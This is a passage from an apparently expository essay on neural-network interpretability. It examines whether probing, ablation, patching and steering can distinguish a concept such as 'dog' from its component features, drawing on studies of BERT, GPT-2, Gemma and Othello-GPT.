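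Control tasks have a weakness even for their original purpose, because a good control score may not be due to the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this doubt after its probing method scored 74.5 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task, although the paper's other tests had suggested that the method was highly selective. Hewitt and Liang's figures support the doubt. The same linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on the control task at ELMo's first layer and 65.2 per cent at its second, so the score also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from that layer.

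Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still used selectivity to track 12 linguistic concepts during the training of two language models in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They also measured how sensitive each model's training loss was to the directions the probes found. That measure wouldn't tell a whole concept from its parts either, because if a network uses snouts, fur and eyes to recognise dogs, its loss will be sensitive to a direction made up of those three.

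A control is more useful when its labels test a specific alternative explanation. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether copying a model's internal state from one point in its written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. States from earlier points succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control. On average, their chance of ranking a successful state above a failed one was higher than the control's by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

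To apply the same idea to dogs, the researcher shuffles the "dog" labels among pictures that show the same parts. Each combination of parts keeps the same proportion of "dog" labels, so a probe that only adds up snout, fur and eyes still scores 95 per cent. Its selectivity therefore drops to zero.

### Untrained networks and description length

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with an untrained baseline, which fed ELMo's trained word embeddings through layers with random weights. Linear probes were almost equally accurate on the two, labelling 96.3 per cent of words correctly on the baseline and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was much higher on the trained layer, at 31.4 against 20.6. Hewitt and Liang conclude that probes on the untrained layers relied much more on recognising individual words. They also describe earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, who found that trained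 models clearly outperformed untrained ones when the probe had fewer examples to learn from.

A linear probe for dogs would do much better on a trained layer with snout, fur and eye neurons than on an untrained layer, because random weights rarely produce a good snout detector. The comparison would show that training had created features useful for recognising dogs, but not whether they included a dog detector or only its parts.

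Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its score. Suppose one person has the photographs' activations and labels, and another has only the activations. The first person sends a few labels in full. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the first person uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They repeat this until all the labels have been sent. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave it. If the probe has to memorise the labels, its early predictions are poor and the total message is long. Voita and Titov report that this measure is more informative and more stable than accuracy.

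A probe can easily learn to add up three parts, since it has only three weights and a constant to find. For 10,000 photographs in the noisy-parts example, the labels would take about 2,100 bits to encode, plus a few dozen for learning the weights, compared with 10,000 bits without the layer. A short description therefore shows that the rule is simple, which is also true of a sum of parts.

### What does the layer add to the parts?

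*Conditional probing* measures what a layer adds to a baseline, so it can target precursors directly. This improves on probing the two separately and subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's. The paper gives the example of a layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word alone doesn't determine it. Probed alone, this layer would score worse than the word embeddings, even though it supplies the information they lack.

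When the researchers subtracted the scores, ELMo's first layer led its second by 0.04 bits of information about broad parts of speech. When they conditioned on the word embeddings instead, the lead fell to 0.02 bits, because the embeddings already supplied much of the information behind the first layer's apparent advantage.

For the dog probe, the baseline would be the values of the known parts. The table compares three layers in the noisy-parts example. The first has only the parts, the second has a dog neuron that fires for any two parts, and the third has a dog neuron that also depends on how the parts are arranged, which brings the probe to 99 per cent.

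| Control | Parts only | Dog neuron for any two parts | Dog neuron that uses arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity, random labels | 45 points | 45 points | 49 points |
| Untrained network | Trained layer wins | Trained layer wins | Trained layer wins |
| Description length, 10,000 photographs | About 2,100 bits | About 2,100 bits | About 800 bits |
| Selectivity, labels shuffled within part combinations | 0 | 0 | 4 points |
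| Conditional probing, given the parts | 0 | 0 | 4 points |

The first three controls give good results for all three layers. The last two give zero unless the layer adds something beyond the sum of the parts, but they miss the dog neuron in the middle column, whose value the parts determine completely.

Conditional probing can find such a neuron in the exact-conjunction example if the probe has to predict the dog value instead of classifying the pictures. The gain in explained variance is 4/7, although classification accuracy doesn't improve. The test pictures still have to include near misses, and a wide random layer could also produce a gain.

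The baseline also has to include every relevant part. If the researcher conditions only on snout and fur, the eye neuron alone raises accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent, even though the layer has no dog feature. A real network may use parts that nobody has named, so a gain over a short list of parts is weak evidence of a dog feature.

### What the probe's weights reveal

Another test is to look for the parts in the dog probe itself. A researcher can fit separate probes for snout, fur and eyes, then find the weighted sum of their directions that comes closest to the dog probe's weights. If the layer contains only those parts, the sum should account for nearly all of the weights. A large remainder could come from a dog feature, another part, or neurons that the probe uses only to cancel noise.

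A probe will often use the parts even when a perfect dog neuron is available, which makes the comparison less clear. Suppose the exact-conjunction layer has a neuron that outputs 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. The maximum-margin probe leaves the widest gap between dogs and other pictures. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same direction as its weights grow.

Let each part have weight a and the dog neuron weight d. The pictures closest to a dog are near misses with one part missing. They differ from a dog in two activations, the missing part and the dog neuron, so their total is lower by a + d. To find the widest gap, we hold this difference at 1 and make the weights as small as possible:

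minimise 3a² + d², where a + d = 1

The solution is a = 1/4 and d = 3/4, so the weights are in the proportion 1, 1, 1 for the parts and 3 for the dog neuron. The cosine between the probe and the dog neuron, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, is

3 / √(1² + 1² + 1² + 3²) = 3 / √12 ≈ 0.87

The dog neuron could classify every picture by itself, with a gap of 1. Adding the parts widens the gap to about 1.15, so the fitting procedure includes them. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a cosine of 0.87 between the probe and the dog neuron would look like a near match, but half of the probe's total for a dog picture (3 out of 6) comes from the parts.

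The hidden-parts test detects the dog neuron in this case. Without the constant, pictures with zero, one, two and three parts have totals of 0, 1, 2 and 6. Hiding one part of a complete dog therefore lowers the total by 4, while hiding each further part lowers it by only 1.

The proportion also depends on how strongly the dog neuron responds. If it outputs 1/3 for a dog instead of 1, the same calculation gives it the same weight as each part. The cosine then falls to 0.5, and the neuron supplies only a tenth of the probe's total for a dog, even though the layer contains "dog" just as explicitly as before.

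In the noisy-parts example, the probe may not use the dog neuron at all. The log-odds of a dog are exactly a weighted sum of the three parts, so the best-fitting logistic regression gives zero weight to a neuron that fires for any two parts. The probe's weights are then the same whether or not the layer contains this neuron.

The weights also depend on how the probe is fitted. Some researchers use the difference between a layer's average activations for positive and negative examples as the probe's direction. In the same example, this gives weights of 0.8 for snout, 0.7 each for fur and eyes, and 0.9 for the dog neuron, the largest of the four. A large weight on a dog neuron can therefore help show that the neuron exists, but a small weight doesn't rule it out.

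### Tracing what makes a probe fire

Real layers rarely have neurons with labels on them, so researchers need another way to break down the probe's total. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and probes usually read this total. A neuron j contributes its activation aⱼ times a fixed list of numbers vⱼ. A probe on the residual stream therefore has the total

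w·h + b = b + w·(input embedding) + w·(attention outputs) + Σⱼ aⱼ(w·vⱼ)

plus any constants that the layers add. The attention outputs bring in information from other words. Each term in the final sum is one neuron's direct contribution, so a researcher could see how much of a dog's total comes from snout neurons and how much from a dog neuron. The formula doesn't show what made those neurons fire.

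Concept-Targeted Attribution, which Palit and colleagues introduced in August 2026, traces the probe's total further back. It replaces the model's blocks of neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary whose features reproduce what the blocks add to the residual stream at their own layer and later ones. For a given prompt, the method holds the model's nonlinear steps at the values they take on that prompt. Every remaining path is then a chain of multiplications and additions, so researchers can calculate each feature's influence on any later number. Palit and colleagues traced the probe's total rather than the score of the next word, which earlier work had traced.

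The experiments used Gemma-2-2B and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, and tested four concepts: toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning. The reasoning probe distinguished questions that require combining several facts from questions that require only one. Each probe's direction was the difference between the average activations for 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples, split between training and validation. In Gemma, probe accuracy at the layers chosen for tracing ranged from 80 per cent for sentiment to 90 per cent for toxicity. The earlier finding about circuit shape rests on a rank correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual accuracy.

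Palit and colleagues ran the removal experiment described earlier on all four concepts. They also tried the reverse, removing features that appeared only in the next-word circuit. The table shows the average total for Gemma and how often the most likely next word changed.

| Concept | Original total | Probe-only features removed | Next word changed | Output-only features removed | Next word changed |
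|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 101.8 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 28.7 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | −20.9 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 41.8 | 100% |

The split is clearest for toxicity and sentiment. For truthfulness, the features that the two circuits shared mattered more. Removing them lowered the total to 2.9 and changed the next word in 67 per cent of cases. In Llama, the toxicity result was similar, but the truthfulness probe was only 55 per cent accurate, and removing its features barely changed its total.

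The features provide more evidence about precursors than the removals do. Two first-layer features accounted for much of the toxicity probe's behaviour. One fires on insults about a person's intelligence and the other on strong swear words and slurs. Each was present in about half the prompts. A weighted sum based on the presence or absence of individual features predicted how the probe ranked prompts, with a rank correlation above 0.66 at every layer and a peak of 0.86.

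We would expect this from a probe that adds up offensive words, as the dog probe adds up snouts, fur and eyes. Palit and colleagues tried to prevent it by pairing each toxic sentence with a polite version on the same topic, so that the probe couldn't rely on topical keywords. But the polite versions leave out the insults and swear words, so the probe can still rely on those. The model may also have a broader toxicity feature, but a probe could score 90 per cent on these pairs without one.

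The other probes are harder to explain in this way. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and fired almost equally for positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion. A weighted sum of features explained at most 23 per cent of the variance in the sentiment probe's totals and 14 per cent in the reasoning probe's. The model may have combined simpler features before the probe read them. But the sums used only whether each feature was present, not how strongly it fired, which Palit and colleagues acknowledge could miss part of the signal.

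For a dog probe, how the features reach the probe would matter more than which features they are. If snout, fur and eye features feed the probe directly, the probe is adding them up. If they feed an intermediate feature that in turn feeds the probe, the network has probably combined them first. The result is less reliable if the dictionary merges several features or leaves some out.

### Looking for the dog neuron itself

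If most neurons had a single clear meaning, a researcher could search a layer for a dog neuron without a probe. Several studies from 2026 suggest this is more realistic than many researchers had thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's activity about as sparsely as learned dictionaries do, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

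In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

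The essay also revises the account of InceptionV1. Cammarata helped find the circuit in which the network seemed to store its car feature among dog neurons. He now thinks he and Olah misread it, because no later neuron uses that combination. He attributes the confusing neurons in the network's last layers mainly to flaws in its architecture. When he retrained the network with newer design features, at the same size and on the same data, at least 99 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

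In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. They still found some neurons with several unrelated meanings.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases.

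With neurons like these, a researcher could look for one that fires in response to dogs, check whether its incoming weights come from snout, fur and eye neurons, and test it on foxes and partly hidden dogs. The formula for the probe's total would then show how much that neuron contributes. Failing to find such a neuron would also be stronger evidence than before that the model has no dog feature, although the feature could still be spread over several neurons.

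*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* measured how many neurons 23 language models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. inneratom-ai (2026) found that, from the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed for each token grew about twentyfold. A probe's total in a large model could therefore have very many contributors, even if each is easy to describe. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older model, the main directions of variation in activations give better explanations than single neurons.

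Where the researcher looks also matters. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers probably represent extra features as overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons. If so, a probe on the residual stream reads the layer where its features overlap most, and breaking the probe's total down by neuron would help to separate them.

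A dog neuron might well detect dogs less accurately than a dog probe. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lower accuracy is a disadvantage for a content filter, but it matters less for deciding whether a network has formed a concept, because a trained probe can gain accuracy by combining clues that the network has never combined.

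## Can changing the activations settle the question?

A probe measures activations without changing them, so it can't show whether the network's output depends on what the probe detects. Researchers test this by changing the activations partway through a run and checking whether the output changes. These tests can show that a network uses a direction, but if a layer has only snout, fur and eye neurons, the direction that adds them up can also pass the usual tests.

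Ablation removes a neuron or a direction. To remove a direction w of length one, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along it:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

If the network needs the component of the activation h along the probe direction w, removing it should make the output worse. Steering instead adds the direction, h′ = h + αw, and the researcher checks whether the output changes as the strength α grows.

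Activation patching copies activations from one input's run into another's. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher records a layer's activation on that sentence and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the layer probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Subspace patching copies only the component along a direction v, from run A into run B:

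h_B′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

### Decodable but not needed

Two studies from 2020 argued for testing separately whether a model uses the information a probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They then trained probes, here small neural networks, to detect tense in other sentences.

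The probes did about equally well on both. For a model that averaged its activations over the sentence, they were right 82.8 per cent of the time when tense had been useless in training and 82.9 per cent when it had varied. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Much of the information about tense came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. With random initial embeddings, both scores fell to about 63 per cent.

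Ravichander and colleagues also trained models to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, after inserting the letter "c" at random into half the strings. The inserted letter had nothing to do with the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller layers retained less of this information.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) directly tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, uses the grammatical properties that probes can find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used from BERT's activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probe did no better than always giving the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

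| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
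| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before the removals, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly, because in this test it could see the word it had to predict. Probes detected phrase boundaries well, but removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the boundaries in earlier layers. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to how much removal lowered BERT's accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.085, though six properties are too few to measure a correlation well.

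The first row is weak evidence of use, because the method removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment on three of the properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property.

They then tried methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per category, based on the difference between that category's average activation and the average of the rest. For grammatical relations, this meant removing 41 directions instead of 779. Word prediction fell to 79.5 per cent, while removing 41 random directions left it at 94.0. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered it only to 86.8. BERT seems to use grammatical relations,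 but most of the original 87-point drop came from removing other information along with them.

### Steering a snout into a dog

An intervention can succeed without any collateral damage to word prediction or anything else the researcher measures, and still not distinguish a dog from its parts. In the exact-conjunction example, suppose the layer has only the three part neurons, and a neuron in the next layer computes

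dog output = max(0, snout + fur + eyes − 2)

The dog probe weights the parts equally, so its direction is (1, 1, 1), up to length. The table shows what happens when a researcher intervenes along this direction.

| Intervention | Activation before | Activation after | Dog output before | Dog output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering: add 0.7 to each part | (1, 0, 0) | (1.7, 0.7, 0.7) | 0 | 1.1 |
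| Patching along the direction from a dog picture | (1, 0, 0) | (1.67, 0.67, 0.67) | 0 | 1 |
| Ablation | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

A picture of a real dog produces a dog output of 1. Steering raises the output for a picture with only a snout above 1, while patching produces an output of exactly 1. Ablation makes the network fail to detect the dog. All three interventions work, although the layer has no dog neuron.

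Changes to the activations work because the neuron in the next layer adds up the parts with the same weights as the probe. The researcher can conclude that the network uses the sum of snout, fur and eyes, but not that it has already computed "dog" in this layer, because that happens one layer later.

The steered activation also couldn't come from any picture, because the part neurons output only 0 or 1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) argues that interventions commonly push activations into such unnatural states, and proves that some kinds of patching must eventually do so. But avoiding unnatural states doesn't solve the precursor problem. Copying the whole layer from a dog picture gives (1, 1, 1), an ordinary activation, and the output is again 1.

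Patching one neuron at a time is more informative. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) considers a circuit in which C is on only if A and B are both on. Copying A's "on" value into a run where both are off leaves C off, because B is still off. Copying A's "off" value into a run where both are on turns C off.

Copying only the snout neuron's activation from a dog picture into a picture of an empty kitchen leaves the dog output at 0, and so does copying only the fur or eye neuron's. If the layer had a dog neuron that later layers relied on, copying that neuron's activation would be enough to raise the dog output. But copying one neuron at a time can miss a dog feature spread over several neurons. Patching along a direction could find such a feature, but it would also raise the dog output if the direction were just the sum of the snout, fur and eye features.

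### What else does the edit break?

A better test is to check what happens to other tasks that depend on the parts. Ablating the probe's direction in the layer without a dog neuron changes a lone snout from

(1, 0, 0) to (2/3, −1/3, −1/3)

The snout signal is now weaker, and the fur and eye neurons have negative values that they never normally take. Suppose that other neurons in the next layer help recognise pigs by detecting a snout when the snout value is above 0.5. Before the ablation, this threshold gives the right answer for all eight combinations of parts. Afterwards it misses every snout that appears with fur or eyes, so it is right for only five. Even a newly trained snout probe could get at most seven right, because pictures with all three parts and pictures with none both become (0, 0, 0).

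Now suppose the layer also has a separate dog neuron that later layers use to recognise dogs. Setting that neuron to zero stops them from recognising dogs, but leaves the snout, fur and eye values unchanged and doesn't affect pig recognition.

The researcher should therefore look for an edit that damages dog recognition without damaging other tasks that use the parts. Harding's condition that an edit must leave other properties unchanged already implied that no such edit exists in the layer without a dog neuron.

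The researcher also has to remove the right direction. When a dog neuron is present, the probe that leaves the widest gap between dogs and other pictures still gives each part a weight of 1, compared with 3 for the dog neuron. Ablating that probe's direction changes a dog picture from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), where the last number is the dog neuron. This halves the parts' values even though the layer has an explicit dog feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) similarly reports that the trained probe gave some weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept's own features.

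Damage to pig recognition therefore shows that the edit affected the parts, but the layer might still have a dog feature. An edit that damages only dog recognition is much stronger evidence that the layer has one. The researcher still needs to test tasks that depend on all the relevant parts, because a direction that represents only ears could look like a separate dog feature if nobody tests for ears.

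An edit can also fail to affect dog recognition even when the layer has a dog neuron that the network normally uses, because later layers might recompute "dog" from the parts the edit left intact. Makelov and colleagues mention a real version of this problem, in which backup components become active after a researcher changes the usual ones.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on completeness, meaning how fully they change the target property, and selectivity, meaning how little they change other properties. It combines the two using a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well just because it is perfectly selective. For dogs, the two goals conflict, because removing every trace of "dog" also means removing the evidence that snouts, fur and eyes provide.

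### Can patching create the pathway it finds?

Subspace patching can also fail by making the network use a direction that it doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues show this with a tiny network that copies a number x from input to output. Its three hidden neurons have activations (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron carries x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0. The output therefore comes entirely from the third neuron.

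Suppose we patch from a run with x = 5 into one with x = 1, along an equal mix of the first two neurons. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first neuron differed between the runs, and the patch used that difference to change the second neuron, which can affect the output. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores x along the patched direction, even though the patch left the third neuron unchanged.

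A researcher could make the same mistake with the dog neuron in the network that an engineer retrained to recognise indoor scenes. Later layers don't use that neuron, but patching along a direction that combines it with a dormant neuron could change the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. After a clause about Mary and John going to a shop, the model has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The researchers used optimisation to find directions that seemed to carry the order of the two names, then patched between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows the percentage of the model's log-odds lead for the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100 per cent means the model favours the wrong name on average.

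| What the patch copied | Block of neurons in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Component along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the part that the relevant later components can't read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. The direction in the block of neurons loses most of its effect without the unreadable part, and copying the whole block slightly helps the model get the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with a stronger effect.

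Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They see it as a fact about how networks distribute information over neurons. They apply the same check to the tiny network's third neuron, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they remove the part of its direction that the output step can't read, the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8.

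After that calculation, the shortened direction has a length less than one. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, so the check doesn't distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer can swap the two directions' roles.

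The argument about GPT-2 is more important. Patching the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own experiments, patching changed the answer as intended 4 per cent of the time in the block and 70 per cent of the time in the residual stream. They also point out that log-odds can halve without any real change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

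This last point doesn't fit the GPT-2 result very well. The model initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1, so removing 46.7 per cent of its average lead in log-odds reduces the odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that such a shift matters because several components usually contribute to an answer. Still, both groups agree that the block isn't where GPT-2 mainly represents the order of the names. Researchers who looked only at the change in log-odds could easily have concluded that it was.

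Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment. In it, Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that changed a model's answer about a landmark, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may just insert the other fact's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for new facts.

Checking for unreadable parts doesn't solve the precursor problem either. In the exact-conjunction layer, the next neuron reads the whole direction (1, 1, 1), so there is no unreadable part to remove.

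### Is the probe's direction necessary?

Steering tests whether adding a direction is enough to change the network's behaviour. Researchers often use ablation to test whether the direction is necessary, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that removing one direction usually leaves the information in place. If a layer stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), a probe might read only the first copy. If that copy is removed, a new probe can still read the second. The network's performance may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy it uses, but neither result shows whether the network needs y.

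Jiang tested small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones. Removing a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent on this task and one other, and new probes recovered the information. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing. In nine of ten combinations of task and network, this destroyed 78 to 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance, while removing the same number of random directions destroyed less than 4 per cent. In one run, however, the network still solved the task even though no linear probe could still read the answer from the layer.

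Jiang recommends training a new probe after every ablation. This is a good check for duplicate information, but it gives a strange result for dogs. In the layer without a dog neuron, ablating (1, 1, 1) makes a dog picture identical to a picture with no parts, so no new probe can separate them. If the layer has a dog neuron and the researcher removes only that neuron, a new probe can still detect dogs from the parts, so the check would suggest that "dog" was still there. Removing more directions until the probe failed would also damage the parts.

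Researchers can also ablate the features behind a probe separately, as Palit and colleagues did. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did the same for a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They used a sparse dictionary to rank features twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12 per cent of the top features appeared in both rankings.

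Removing between 16 and 54 of these shared features changed 13 to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The difference was smaller when the researchers chose features using half the data and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then changed 12.2 per cent of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent. The shared features could still be precursors. A snout neuron would be on both lists for a dog probe, because it contributes to the probe's total and to the network's answer.

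A good probe direction may also be a poor one for steering. A probe, like Kriegeskorte and Douglas's decoder, may give a neuron weight only to cancel noise. Steering along the probe's direction then changes that neuron, even though it has nothing to do with dogs. Steering along the difference between the average activations for dogs and for other pictures leaves that neuron unchanged.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between these two extremes:

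w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that cancels more noise, and a large λ gives one close to Δμ. To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker steered along each one just hard enough to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by a fixed amount.

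They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion weights. The best direction for steering was consistently closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was, and the two differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. But choosing Δμ doesn't avoid precursors. In the noisy-parts example, Δμ points in almost exactly the same direction as the probe's weights, and both add up the parts.

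Sometimes steering along an accurate probe's direction has the opposite of the intended effect. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the small language model Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two perfectly. The difference between their average activations also separated them perfectly, but steering along it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

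A direction based on cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" worked better, reducing invented answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. It was still nearly at right angles to the direction that produced refusals, with a cosine of 0.12. The model may have been detecting unfamiliar names without that information affecting whether it refused. Even before the first layer, the length of a name's embedding separated real from invented names 83 per cent of the time.

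The same model gave a very different result for output format. A single direction detected whether the model would wrap its answer in code-formatting marks. When the researchers added that same direction, it removed the marks every time. None of 100 random directions did so.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering against hallucinations along probe directions had a 0 per cent success rate across several model designs and sizes. It concludes that the probes detect correlates of the process that produces hallucinations, and leaves open whether some other direction could control that process. A failed steering experiment doesn't show that a layer lacks the concept, because the model may compute a value that later layers don't use for that behaviour.

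## Has the same mistake been made with language models?

The clearest case is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on a board game, although the probe that computed the last step was nonlinear. Probes for truth and lies are more mixed. Some seem to detect precursors of truth, and others detect cues that only correlated with truth in the probes' training data.

### A board in black and white

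In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of square names such as "E3", without any description of the rules or the board, and learned to predict a legal next move.

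The model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained only on games with three of the four possible openings still made illegal predictions just 0.02 per cent of the time.

To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the probes' error at the best layer.

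| Probe | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear, with one hidden layer | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The nonlinear probe did badly on the untrained model, so the probe wasn't computing the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model represented the board, and that this representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

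They also tested whether the model used the board state that the nonlinear probe decoded. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, fell from 2.68 to 0.12. For positions that no legal game could reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

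### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler description of the same model. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and both follow the same rules, so the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player about to move, not on their colour. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours" from that player's point of view, a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer. In the same comparison, a linear probe for black, white and empty reached 75.0 per cent, and a nonlinear one reached 98.7 per cent.

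The two descriptions differ by an XOR, which a linear probe can't compute from two separate features. Let M be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move, and let W be 1 if that player is white. The disc is black if exactly one of these is 1. A direction for "mine" therefore indicates black on black's turns and white on white's turns, so over a whole game it gives a linear probe almost no help with colour. A probe that could tell empty squares from occupied ones but had to guess the colours would be right about 76 per cent of the time, which is close to the linear probes' accuracy.

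A nonlinear probe needs only one hidden neuron to fix this:

black = M + W − 2 × max(0, M + W − 1)

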